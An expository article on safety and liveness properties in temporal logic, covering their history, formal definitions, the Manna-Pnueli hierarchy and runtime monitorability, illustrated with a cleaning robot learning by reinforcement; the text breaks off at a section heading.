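# Safety and liveness properties, and what each demands of a learning agent

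## Background: runs, properties and agents that learn

In computer science, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Computer scientists introduced the distinction in the 1970s to organise proofs about programs that run forever. It now also matters in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions to take.

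Take a robot that cleans one floor of a building. The floor has an open stairwell, which the robot can fall into, and a dock, where it charges its battery. Its owner has three requirements, each of which has a short form in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time:

- The robot never enters the stairwell: G not stairs.
- The robot eventually reaches the dock: F dock.
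- The robot returns to the dock again and again, without end: G F dock.

G means "always" and F means "eventually". The stairwell requirement is a safety property, and both dock requirements are liveness properties. The owner needs the dock requirements because a robot that never leaves its starting tile meets the stairwell requirement but does nothing useful.

### Where the terms come from

The terms "safety" and "liveness" go back to Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), a paper about programs in which several processes run at once. Earlier correctness proofs dealt mostly with programs that take an input, compute something and stop. Robert Floyd had shown in 1967 how to prove partial correctness and termination for such programs. Partial correctness means that if the program starts on proper input and stops, its output is right. Termination means that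 it does stop. Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* that few multiprocess algorithms are supposed to stop. An operating system, for example, is meant to keep running, and if it stops on its own, it has crashed. Partial correctness and termination therefore had to be generalised.

Lamport generalized Floyd's two notions to programs that need not stop. Partial correctness became one case of the claim that something will not happen (the program does not stop with a wrong answer), and termination became one case of the claim that something must happen. In the paper's opening example, a producer process puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer process takes them out. Both loop forever. Lamport proves that the number of messages in the buffer stays between 0 and b at every step, so the producer never writes into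 a full buffer and the consumer never reads from an empty one. This is a safety property of a program with no final output. A liveness property of the same program is that every message the producer sends eventually reaches the consumer.

The wording about bad and good things came later, in Owicki and Lamport's *Proving Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (1982). Owicki and Lamport also explain why a proof of liveness has to assume fairness, meaning that every process gets its turn sooner or later, while a proof of safety does not, an asymmetry already present in 1977. If the computer always gives the next step to the producer and never to the consumer, no safety property breaks, but the messages never arrive. Similarly, if somebody keeps the door to the dock's room shut forever, the robot can still avoid the stairwell, but it cannot reach the dock.

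Lamport borrowed the terms "safety" and "liveness" loosely from Petri nets, diagrams that model concurrent systems as tokens moving between places. According to Lamport's note on *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, safety of a Petri net is one particular safety property in Lamport's sense, but liveness of a Petri net is not a liveness property.

"Safety" is a technical term here that describes the form of a requirement. In everyday use and in safety engineering, the word is about harm, such as death, injury or damage. The two meanings only partly overlap. *Safety and Liveness*, Wayne's introduction for software engineers, includes among its examples the rule that a program never uses more than 500 kb of memory, which a program can break without hurting anyone. Some requirements that protect people are liveness properties instead, because they require something to get done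 eventually. An example is "if a person falls, the robot eventually calls for help". The technical term is also distinct from "AI safety", the field that studies how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. That field needs both safety and liveness properties, along with many things that nobody knows how to write as a formula.

### Runs, prefixes and properties

A state describes the whole situation at one moment. For the robot, it might be the tile the robot is on and its remaining battery charge. A run is an infinite sequence of states, one for each time step, and a prefix is the first n steps of a run. The requirements above depend on only two facts about a state, whether the robot is in the stairwell and whether it is on the dock. A labelling function provides these facts by mapping each state to a label, which is the list of basic statements that are true in that state. An LTL formula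 is true or false of the resulting sequence of labels.

Runs are infinite even when the system halts. In that case, Owicki and Lamport repeat the last state forever, which they call a notational convenience without deep significance. Still, the convention determines whether some halted runs satisfy a property. If the robot's battery runs out in the hallway before it has ever docked, and nobody comes, its run is a finite stretch of cleaning followed by the same hallway state forever, which violates F dock.

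A property is the set of runs that count as acceptable. Lamport's textbook *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) describes it as a condition that an individual execution either satisfies or does not, and a program satisfies the property only if every one of its possible executions does. Some sensible requirements are not properties in this sense, because they cannot be judged from a single run. "The robot could still get back to the dock" compares what happened with what might have happened instead, and "the robot takes 50 steps on average to reach the dock" depends on many runs.

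Amir Pnueli brought temporal logic into computer science in 1977, the year of Lamport's paper. LTL adds four operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

| Operator | Holds of a run when | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds one step later | X dock: the robot is on the dock at the next step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | F dock: the robot is on the dock now or will be |
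| G φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | G not stairs: the robot never enters the stairwell |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that | (not stairs) U dock: the robot reaches the dock without entering the stairwell on the way |

Only X and U need to be defined directly. A formula without temporal operators holds of a run if it is true in the run's first state. X φ holds of a run if φ holds of the same run with its first state removed. φ U ψ holds of a run if there is some step k, possibly 0, such that ψ holds of the part of the run that starts at step k, and φ holds of the part that starts at step i for every i smaller than k. F φ is shorthand for "true U φ", and G φ is shorthand for "not F not φ", since φ always holds if "not φ" never does.

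U places no constraint on the run after its second condition is first met, so a robot that reaches the dock, leaves again and then falls down the stairs has satisfied (not stairs) U dock. The order of nested operators also matters. G F dock means that at every step the robot is either at the dock or will visit it later, so it is at the dock at infinitely many steps. F G dock means that from some step onward the robot stays at the dock forever. A robot that keeps leaving the dock on its rounds forever can satisfy G F dock but not F G dock.

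Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) point out in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that many standard reinforcement learning tasks fit this notation. In Cart-Pole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced upright, written G up. In Mountain-Car, an underpowered car has to get up a hill, written F goal. Swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is written F G up.

### Agents, rewards and probabilities

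One can reason about Lamport's programs from their text, but a learning agent starts out not knowing how its surroundings respond to its actions. The usual model of those surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. On a dry tile, for example, the action "forward" might always move the robot one tile ahead, while on a wet tile it might do so with probability 0.9 and send the robot sideways with probability 0.1.

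A policy is a rule that chooses the agent's action from what has happened so far. Often the choice needs to depend only on the current state, but for LTL requirements it may need to depend on more of the history. Suppose a robot has to visit the kitchen and then the dock, and both lie off the same corridor. Which way it should turn in the corridor depends on whether it has been to the kitchen yet, which can't be determined from its position. Yang and colleagues therefore let their policies depend on the whole history.

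Training usually proceeds in episodes, which are finite stretches of behaviour. Each episode ends with a reset, which returns the agent to the starting state. A reset takes no effort in a simulator, but someone has to retrieve a physical robot that ends up at the bottom of a stairwell.

The signal that the agent learns from is the reward, a number that it receives at each step. Reinforcement learning algorithms typically look for the policy with the highest expected discounted return. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the discounted return is

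r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Discounting keeps the sum finite: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 100. It also makes delay expensive. Suppose the robot gets a single reward of 1 when it first reaches the dock. Reaching it at step 10 is then worth 0.90, at step 100 it is worth 0.37, and at step 1,000 about 0.00004. F dock makes no such difference between early and late, and a run that gets to the dock at step 1,000 satisfies it just as fully as one that gets there at step 10.

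For an LTL requirement, the satisfaction probability replaces the expected return. It is the probability that a run produced by a given policy has the property. An MDP without a policy leaves the choice of actions open, so it determines only the highest and lowest satisfaction probabilities across all policies, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains. A policy specifies how actions are chosen, which turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) defines the satisfaction probability as an average over the runs of this process, in which a run counts as 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it does not. The aim is to find the policy with the highest average in an environment whose transition probabilities the agent does not know.

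A run either has a property or lacks it, while a policy has it with some probability. When runs are infinite, that probability can be far from the probability that a single trip goes well. Suppose the robot's route to the dock passes the stairwell, and on each pass it falls in with probability 0.01, independently of the other passes. One trip goes well 99% of the time, and a hundred trips in a row go well about 37% of the time. If the trips never stop, the probability that the robot never falls is 0, so the policy has satisfaction probability 0 for G not stairs.

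The opposite holds for eventual success. Suppose each of the robot's attempts to get onto the dock succeeds with probability 0.01, again independently, and the robot keeps trying until it succeeds. The probability that it succeeds within a hundred attempts is about 63%, and the satisfaction probability of F dock is 1. Runs in which every attempt fails are still possible, but together they have probability 0. Those runs would make the robot incorrect under Lamport's standard, which requires every possible execution to satisfy the property, but they don't lower the satisfaction probability.

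People who can tolerate some failures often write a threshold into the requirement. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a specification consists of an LTL formula and a number p, and a policy meets it if the probability of satisfying the formula is at least p. One fall into the stairwell proves that the run violated G not stairs, but it doesn't prove that the policy's satisfaction probability is below 0.99, since a policy that meets that threshold can still fall occasionally.

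Even for a single run, we may never know whether it satisfies a property, because nobody can observe a whole run. The learner, the trainer that computes its rewards, and any monitor (a program that watches the agent and raises an alarm) have only the steps taken so far. Suppose that after 10,000 steps the robot has neither fallen nor docked. If it had fallen, we could find the exact step in the record. Lamport's textbook uses this idea to characterise safety informally, saying that when a run violates a safety property, one can point to the place where it does. We can't point to a place where the robot violates F dock, because it might still dock at step 10,001. Establishing that a run violates F dock may require inspecting the entire infinite run.

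This affects the rewards used in training. Hau and Abate (2026), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, observe that an LTL task yields a positive reward only once the agent has fully satisfied it, which in practice means at the end of the episode. For G F dock, the agent never reaches that point, because after any number of visits it must still make infinitely many more. This raises the question of what a learner, its trainer and its monitor can establish about whole runs when they only ever see prefixes.

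## 1985 to 1990: the formal definitions and the split of every property

How much can be determined from a prefix depends on the property. Between 1985 and 1990, computer scientists made this dependence exact by replacing informal talk of bad things and good things with formal definitions.

### The two definitions

Lamport had published a formal definition of safety by 1984, but liveness stayed informal until Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined the two side by side. Let σ be a run and σᵢ its first i states. Let α be any finite sequence of states, β any infinite one, and αβ the run that begins with α and goes on with β. Write σ ⊨ P if the run σ has the property P, and σ ⊭ P if it does not. Then:

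- P is a safety property if ∀σ: (σ ⊭ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ⊭ P).
- P is a liveness property if ∀α ∃β: αβ ⊨ P.

A prefix is bad for P if every continuation of it violates P. P is a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix, and P is a liveness property if it has no bad prefixes.

If a run violates a safety property, it has a shortest bad prefix, and the last state of that prefix marks the moment of violation. All longer prefixes of the run are bad too, so nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation. A liveness property has no such moment, because whatever the robot has done so far, some continuation still satisfies the property.

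Detecting when a safety property is violated can require remembering earlier states. *Defining Safety and Liveness*, a blog post on the 1985 paper, gives the example "if x = 0, then x = 1 three steps later", a safety property that nobody can check by looking at one state at a time.

Alpern and Schneider also point out that a bad thing happens at an identifiable point, but a good thing need not. The robot's first arrival at the dock does happen at such a point, but G F dock requires infinitely many visits, and no step of the run completes them.

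Lamport's earlier definition instead judges a prefix by repeating its last state forever. The two definitions agree on any property that ignores such repetitions, but they disagree on "the robot changes tile at every step". This is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, because one step without movement violates it permanently. It isn't one under Lamport's, because repeating the last state would violate the property even if the robot had moved at every step so far.

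### Dead ends

The continuation β in the definition of liveness can be any sequence of states, including one the robot cannot produce. A robot at the bottom of the stairwell has therefore not yet violated F dock, because the definition allows a sequence in which its next state is on the dock, even though no action in the actual building leads there.

Lamport (2019), in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*, gives an example of the same thing. A variable x starts at 1, and each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The requirement, that x be odd infinitely often, is a liveness property because an endless run of odd numbers can follow any finite sequence of values. But under the system's rules, x stays even once it has been multiplied by 2, 4 or 6, and the system can no longer meet the requirement. Lamport calls a system and a liveness property machine closed if this can't happen,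 meaning that every finite sequence of steps the system allows can be continued, still under the system's rules, in a way that satisfies the property.

The pair formed by a building with an open stairwell and the property F dock is not machine closed, because the bottom of the stairwell is a dead end, a state from which the robot can no longer reach the required good thing in the given environment. Somebody who knows the floor plan can declare F dock lost at the moment of the fall, but somebody who sees only the prefix and doesn't know which moves the building permits cannot. A learning agent starts out without that knowledge.

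### Looser and stricter definitions of liveness

Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition of liveness would work. Suppose a property P fails their definition but is still counted as a liveness property. Then there is some partial execution α after which every continuation violates P. This makes α irremediable, and therefore a bad thing, so P forbids a bad thing and is at least partly a safety property.

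The argument works only for people who equate bad things with irremediable prefixes, and not everyone did. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck, also in 1985, classified "p until q" as liveness, presumably because q has to happen eventually. Alpern and Schneider reject that classification in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986), because a failure of p before q can't be undone. For the robot, the formula (not stairs) U dock requires a visit to the dock, but a fall on the way there violates it permanently. I think most readers would side with Alpern and Schneider, though they say it would be naive to hope for a proof that a definition of such loose notions is correct.

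Alpern and Schneider test two stricter definitions of liveness. Ordinary liveness allows β to depend on α, whereas uniform liveness requires a single β that works after every α. Absolute liveness, which Sistla proposed, requires that P has at least one run and that putting any finite sequence in front of a run in P gives another run in P. Every absolute liveness property is a uniform liveness property, and every uniform liveness property is a liveness property.

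The robot supplies cases that separate them:

- F dock is an absolute liveness property. If a run visits the dock, it still does so after any number of extra steps at the beginning.
- "Whenever the battery is low, the robot eventually reaches the dock", or G (low → F dock), is a uniform liveness property but not an absolute one. Standing on the dock forever is a continuation that works after every prefix. But take a run in which the battery is never low and the robot never docks. It satisfies the requirement, and it stops doing so if one puts a single low-battery state in front of it.
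- "From some step on, the robot stays in the room where it started" is a liveness property but not a uniform one, since the right continuation depends on the starting room.

The low-battery requirement is a leads-to property, meaning that every event of one type is followed by a later event of another type. Guaranteed service, in which every request eventually gets an answer, has the same form. Alpern and Schneider regard such properties as obvious examples of liveness, so they consider absolute liveness too narrow to define it.

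Absolute liveness properties are still a useful class. Sistla (1994), in *Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic*, pairs them with the stable properties. A property is stable if every run that satisfies it still satisfies it after any finite prefix is removed. Sistla proves that a property is stable exactly when its complement is either empty or an absolute liveness property.

G F dock is both stable and absolutely live, because adding or deleting a finite stretch at the beginning does not change whether the robot docks infinitely often. A robot that makes mistakes for its first thousand steps can still satisfy G F dock, provided that it has not reached a state from which docking infinitely often is impossible.

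### Runs as points in a space

Alpern and Schneider support their definitions with topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which points lie near which others, and credit the idea to Gordon Plotkin. The points here are runs, and two runs are near each other if they share a long prefix. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (1990), Manna and Pnueli define the distance between two different runs as 2⁻ʲ, where j is the number of states before the runs first differ. The distance from a run to itself is 0. Runs that first differ after 3 states are 1/8 apart, and runs that first differ after 10 are about 0.001 apart.

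For each k ≥ 1, let uₖ be the run in which the robot stands in the hallway for k steps, then moves onto the dock and stays there. Let u be the run in which it stands in the hallway forever. The run uₖ agrees with u on the first k states, so its distance from u is 2⁻ᵏ, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. In topological terms, the runs uₖ converge to u. Each uₖ satisfies F dock, but their limit u does not.

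A set is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. F dock is therefore not closed. G not stairs is closed because runs that avoid the stairwell can't converge to a run that enters it. If a run enters the stairwell at its nth state, every run within distance 2⁻ⁿ of it shares that state and so enters the stairwell too.

The safety properties are exactly the closed sets. If P is a safety property and a sequence of runs in P converges to σ, then every prefix of σ is also a prefix of some run in P. So σ has no bad prefix and must be in P. Conversely, suppose that P is closed and σ is not in P. If every prefix of σ had a continuation in P, these continuations would converge to σ, and σ would be in P. So some prefix of σ has no continuation in P, which makes it a bad prefix.

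A set is dense if every point of the space has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, as every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. For runs, this means that every prefix has a continuation in the set. That is also the definition of liveness, so the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

The conjunction of two safety properties is also a safety property, because safety properties are closed sets and the intersection of two closed sets is closed. Liveness properties are dense sets, and two dense sets may have no member in common, as with the rational and irrational numbers. For example, "the robot ends up on the dock forever" and "the robot ends up in the hallway forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness because the conjunction of two liveness properties may not be a liveness property.

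### Every property splits in two

The main theorem of *Defining Liveness* is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The proof doesn't need the topology.

1. Let C be the set of runs that have no prefix that is bad for P. Every run in P is in C, because the run itself continues each of its prefixes.
2. C is a safety property. A run outside C has a prefix that is bad for P. Every other run that begins with this prefix is outside C for the same reason, so the prefix is bad for C as well.
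3. Let L be the set of runs that either are in P or have a prefix that is bad for P.
4. L is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If α is bad for P, all its continuations are in L. If α is not bad for P, it has a continuation in P, and this continuation is in L.
5. P is the intersection of C and L. Runs in P belong to both. A run in C has no prefix that is bad for P, so it can be in L only by being in P.

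C is the closure of P, which consists of P and all the limits of runs in P. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) shows that the theorem needs only three assumptions about closure: the closure of a set contains the set, closing it again adds nothing, and enlarging the set removes nothing from its closure. The paper uses these assumptions to extend the theorem to properties of trees, in which a system's possible futures branch.

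For the requirement "avoid the stairs until the dock is reached", or (not stairs) U dock, the bad prefixes are those in which the robot enters the stairwell without having docked first. C contains the runs with no such prefix, including those in which the robot wanders the hallway forever and reaches neither the stairs nor the dock. L contains the runs in which the robot docks first and those in which it enters the stairwell first, so L is F (dock or stairs). In a run that belongs to both C and L, the robot eventually docks or enters the stairwell, and it doesn't enter the stairwell first, which is the original requirement.

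A fall satisfies this L, so an owner who trained the robot on L alone would count falls as successes. Manna and Pnueli split the same formula more naturally, with F dock as the liveness part. This also works because a run in C that reaches the dock has not fallen on the way. The theorem guarantees that a split exists, but there can be several, and the construction in the proof gives the largest possible liveness part.

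Only the trivial property, which every run has, is both a safety and a liveness property. A run can violate a safety property only by having a bad prefix, and a liveness property has no bad prefixes, so no run can violate a property of both kinds. (The introduction to Manna and Pnueli's paper mistakenly lists the empty property, which no run has, as well. Every prefix is bad for the empty property, so it is a safety property but not a liveness property.) Many properties are neither. Manolios and Trefler give the example "the first symbol is a, and some later symbol differs from a", which combines a safety property with a liveness property.

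If there is more than one state, every property is also the intersection of two liveness properties. For example, G not stairs is the intersection of "the robot never enters the stairwell, or it eventually stays in the dock state forever" and "the robot never enters the stairwell, or it eventually stays in the hallway state forever". Both are liveness properties, because any prefix can be extended to satisfy the first by repeating the dock state forever, or the second by repeating the hallway state forever. No run can end in both states, so a run that satisfies both properties never enters the stairwell. A monitor that checked the two properties separately could never raise an alarm about either, even after the robot has entered the stairwell and the run is certain to violate at least one of them.

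### The Manna and Pnueli hierarchy

F dock and G F dock are both liveness properties, although one visit completes the first and nothing completes the second. Manna and Pnueli's classification separates them. It starts from a set of prefixes and asks how many prefixes of a run belong to the set. Take the prefixes that end on the dock:

- If all prefixes of the run belong to the set, the run satisfies G dock. Properties of this form are the safety properties.
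- If at least one does, the run satisfies F dock. These are the guarantee properties, which other authors call co-safety or reachability properties.
- If infinitely many do, the run satisfies G F dock. These are the recurrence properties, also known as response properties.
- If all but finitely many do, the run satisfies F G dock. These are the persistence properties.

The negation of a safety property is a guarantee property, and vice versa. For example, a run that fails to satisfy G not stairs satisfies F stairs. Recurrence and persistence are related in the same way, since a robot that docks only finitely many times eventually stays away from the dock for good. A property is therefore a guarantee property exactly when every run that satisfies it has a good prefix, after which every continuation satisfies the property. In the topology, guarantee properties are the open sets, the complements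 of the closed ones.

The classes overlap, since every safety property and every guarantee property is also both a recurrence property and a persistence property. For instance, F dock holds exactly if infinitely many prefixes contain a visit to the dock, because once one prefix contains a visit, all longer ones do. Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" gives the obligation properties, such as "if the alarm ever sounds, the robot eventually docks". The same combinations of recurrence and persistence properties give the reactivity properties, which include everything that LTL can express.

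The finitary properties, at the bottom of the hierarchy, are always settled within a fixed number of steps. Examples are X dock and "reach the dock within 100 steps". (Manna and Pnueli use "finitary property" for a set of finite sequences.) If there are only finitely many possible labels, the finitary properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. Suppose a property of both kinds could stay open for any number of steps. Each open prefix has only finitely many one-step extensions, so there would be an infinite run along which the property stays open forever. This is impossible, because the run would have a good prefix if it satisfied the property and a bad prefix if it violated it.

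The hierarchy does not follow the split into safety and liveness. Both F dock and (not stairs) U dock are guarantee properties, but only F dock is a liveness property, because a fall before docking is a bad prefix for (not stairs) U dock. The table gives the narrowest class for each example and shows when a prefix is bad (refutes the property) or good (confirms it).

| Property | Narrowest class | When a prefix refutes it | When a prefix confirms it |
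|---|---|---|---|
| X dock | finitary | whenever the run violates it | whenever the run satisfies it |
| G not stairs | safety | whenever the run violates it | never |
| F dock | guarantee | never | whenever the run satisfies it |
| (not stairs) U dock | guarantee | if the robot falls before docking | whenever the run satisfies it |
| (G not stairs) and (F dock) | obligation | if the robot falls | never |
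| G F dock | recurrence | never | never |
| F G dock | persistence | never | never |

A finite run can confirm F dock but cannot refute it. It can do neither for G F dock, because no finite number of visits confirms it and no finite number of steps without a visit refutes it. A monitor therefore needs a third answer besides yes and no for such cases.

The property (not stairs) U dock requires a robot to reach its dock and stay off the stairs until then. If the robot falls down the stairs before docking, its run has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the property. A robot that circles the hallway forever also violates the property, but without ever producing a bad prefix.

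Most requirements that people write down are safety properties. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a manual page for the temporal logic tool Spot, classifies 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998. Of these, 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties and only 1 is a guarantee property. The remaining 5 are obligation, persistence or reactivity properties, and none is finitary. These counts don't measure how often engineers use each pattern.

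### Invariants and ranks

The two kinds of property also need different proofs. In this example, the robot is in a corridor with tiles numbered 0 to 9, with the stairwell at tile 0 and the dock at tile 9. It starts on tile 3, facing the dock. At each step it moves one tile forward, and it stops at the dock.

To prove G not stairs, one looks for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. "The robot is not on tile 0" is true at the start, but a step can make it false, since a robot on tile 1 that faces the stairwell would move onto tile 0. The stronger statement "the robot faces the dock and is not on tile 0" is an invariant, because any step from such a state moves the robot towards the dock or leaves it in place, and doesn't turn it round. The statement therefore always holds, so the robot never falls.

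An invariant can't prove F dock, because a robot that stands still can preserve many invariants without ever reaching the dock. The proof needs a rank, a measure of the remaining distance that can't decrease forever. Here the rank is the number of steps the robot still needs to reach the dock. It starts at 6 and decreases by 1 with each step until the robot docks. Since it can't go below 0, the robot must arrive. The robot then stays on the dock, so it also satisfies G F dock. If it kept leaving on rounds instead, a proof of G F dock would need a rank that decreases from every reachable state until the robot docks again.

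In a 1986 report, Alpern and Schneider proved this pairing of properties and proof methods, which until then had been known only from experience. They describe properties by Büchi automata, finite machines that read a run state by state and accept it if they pass through marked machine states infinitely often. Such a machine rejects a run either by getting stuck, because it has no transition for the next state, or by circling forever among unmarked machine states. One rules out getting stuck by proving invariants, and circling forever by finding a rank that decreases for as long as the machine circles.

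Alpern and Schneider show that any safety property that a deterministic machine of this kind can describe has a machine that rejects only by getting stuck, so invariants are enough to prove it. A liveness property has a machine that never gets stuck, so the main task is finding the ranks. The proof still needs invariants. In the corridor, the distance to the dock decreases only because the robot faces the dock, which was part of the invariant.

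The machines also let a computer carry out the split described by the decomposition theorem. To get the safety part of a property, the computer deletes every state from which no marked state is reachable and marks the rest. The machine for (not stairs) U dock has the states "waiting", "docked" and "fallen", and only "docked" is marked. The procedure deletes "fallen" and marks "waiting", so the new machine accepts a robot that waits forever but not one that falls before docking.

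Both kinds of proof require a description of every step the system can take. Where no such proof is feasible, Sistla suggests watching the running system for violations, which can in principle detect violations of safety properties but not of liveness properties.

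## 2000 to 2020: what a monitor can detect and what it can enforce

Runtime verification, which means watching running systems for violations, has become its own research field. A monitor follows one run of a system, state by state, whereas a proof has to cover every run. The monitor needs no description of the system, so it also works on systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

### Three verdicts

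Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, let a monitor give one of three verdicts on a prefix u and an LTL formula φ:

- true, if every continuation of u satisfies φ;
- false, if no continuation of u satisfies φ;
- inconclusive, written "?", in all other cases.

A true verdict means that u is a good prefix, and a false verdict means that it is a bad one. With only two verdicts, a monitor could not distinguish a run that has not gone wrong yet from one that can no longer go wrong. For example, (not stairs) U dock is undecided while the robot is in the hallway but decided once it has docked.

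Suppose the robot is in the hallway for two steps, visits the dock, returns to the hallway and then falls down the stairs. The table gives the verdict after each new state.

| Requirement | hallway | hallway | dock | hallway | stairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G not stairs | ? | ? | ? | ? | false |
| F dock | ? | ? | true | true | true |
| G F dock | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A verdict of true or false is final, because extending a good or bad prefix never changes its status. The owner could therefore switch off the monitor for F dock after the third state. The monitor for G F dock was not worth running at all, because no finite sequence of states can settle whether dock holds infinitely often.

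### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer and colleagues construct the monitor automatically, using the Büchi automata that Alpern and Schneider used to describe properties. The construction has five steps:

1. Translate both φ and its negation into Büchi automata. These automata may be nondeterministic, meaning that a state can have several possible successors for the same input.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which it can still accept some infinite run, and discard the others.
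3. Use what remains to read prefixes. If the automaton for φ can read u without getting stuck, some continuation of u satisfies φ. If the automaton for the negation can read u, some continuation violates φ.
4. Make both automata deterministic by keeping track of the set of states that each could be in.
5. Run the two side by side. The output is "false" if the automaton for φ is stuck, "true" if the automaton for the negation is stuck, and "?" if neither is. Finally, merge states that behave identically.

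The two automata can't both get stuck, since any continuation either satisfies φ or violates it.

The negation of F dock is G not dock. The automaton for F dock never gets stuck, because the robot can always dock later, but the automaton for G not dock gets stuck the first time the robot docks. The finished monitor has two states, one that outputs "?" and one that outputs "true". The negation of G F dock is F G not dock. Neither of these automata ever gets stuck, because whatever has happened so far, the robot might still dock infinitely often or never dock again. After merging, the monitor has a single state, which always outputs "?".

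Step 2 is essentially the procedure that extracts the safety part of a property. The monitor derives "false" from the safety part of φ and "true" from the safety part of φ's negation.

In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, because steps 1 and 4 can each increase it exponentially. In practice, monitors tend to be small. Bauer and colleagues tried the construction on 97 specifications from the survey behind the Dwyer patterns, and the monitors were always smaller than the automata they came from.

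The construction also gives each verdict as early as possible, unlike some other methods. For example, G (p or X false) is equivalent to G p because "X false" can never hold, so a prefix is bad as soon as p fails. But a method that looks for an explicit explanation in terms of the formula's parts needs one more state to reject "X false". For G (p or F false), which is also equivalent to G p, such a method never finds an explanation.

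### Monitorability

The monitor for 43 of the 97 specifications (44%) was a single state that outputs "?" forever. By comparison, 12 of Spot's 55 patterns (22%) are recurrence properties. The difference is presumably because engineers use some of those patterns far more often than others.

To say in advance which formulas are worth monitoring, Pnueli and Zaks proposed a definition in 2006. A property is monitorable after a prefix u if there is some finite continuation v such that uv is good or bad. Bauer and colleagues call u ugly if there is no such v, and they call a property monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. In symbols, P is monitorable if

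∀u ∃v: uv is good for P or uv is bad for P,

where u and v are finite.

"Every request is eventually served", or G (request → F served), fails this test. Any prefix u has a continuation that satisfies the property, in which all pending requests are served and no new ones arrive, so u isn't bad. It also has a continuation that violates the property, in which a new request is never served, so u isn't good. The same is true of every extension of u, so every prefix is ugly, including the empty one.

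For other properties, a verdict becomes impossible only after the run has started. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) gives an example of the form "a, and from the next step on, b infinitely often". Let a be "the battery is full" and b be "the robot is on the dock". If the battery isn't full in the first state, the monitor reports a violation immediately. If it is full, the remaining requirement is G F dock, and the monitor will never report anything.

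Every safety property and every guarantee property is monitorable. If P is a safety property, any prefix with a violating continuation can be extended to a bad prefix, and any prefix without one is already good. The same argument works for guarantee properties with "good" and "bad" swapped. F dock is a guarantee property, so it is monitorable even though it is also a liveness property. G F dock is a liveness property that is not monitorable. Boolean combinations of monitorable properties are monitorable too, which covers all the obligation properties.

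The monitorable properties also include some that aren't obligation properties. One example is "the robot docks infinitely often, or the alarm eventually sounds", which is monitorable because an alarm at any point would confirm it. Bauer reports that Falcone and colleagues first concluded that the monitorable properties were exactly the obligation properties, and later corrected this. Bauer also proves that deciding monitorability is PSPACE-complete for properties given as Büchi automata, so a fast test that works for all such automata is unlikely to exist.

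Monitorability requires only that a verdict always remain possible, so a monitor may never reach one. If a monitor for a safety property outputs "?" forever, the run satisfies the property. This inference fails for other monitorable properties, such as the conjunction (G not stairs) and (F dock). Its monitor outputs "?" forever both on a run in which the robot docks and never falls and on a run in which the robot circles the hallway forever, but only the first run satisfies the property.

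### Disagreement about the definition

Researchers disagree about whether such a property should count as monitorable. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same example, "failure never occurs and success is eventually reached". This property is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under several others, because those admit only safety properties, or only some of them.

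Aceto and colleagues resolve this by ranking what a monitor guarantees. The table lists their levels from weakest to strongest, each with a property of infinite runs that reaches that level but not the next.

| Level | What the monitor guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | its verdicts are never wrong | G F dock |
| Informative | it gives a verdict on at least one run | full battery at the start, then G F dock |
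| Persistently informative | after every prefix, a verdict is still possible | (G not stairs) and (F dock) |
| Partially complete | it detects all violations, or all satisfactions | G not stairs, F dock |
| Complete | it detects all violations and all satisfactions | X dock |

A monitor that always outputs "?" is sound for every property, so soundness alone is of little use. Pnueli and Zaks's definition can be read as requiring a property to be monitorable after some prefix, which gives the informative level, or after every prefix, which gives the persistently informative level. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) keeps both readings as separate notions, and *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) still distinguishes three kinds of monitorability.

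I think the levels are more useful than any single definition. Someone who relies on an alarm to protect a robot needs every violation to trigger it, and only violation-completeness provides that. *Monitorability for Runtime Verification* (2023) notes that, in practice, people who build monitors tend to concentrate on safety properties, whose violations always show up in finite time.

### Finer verdicts

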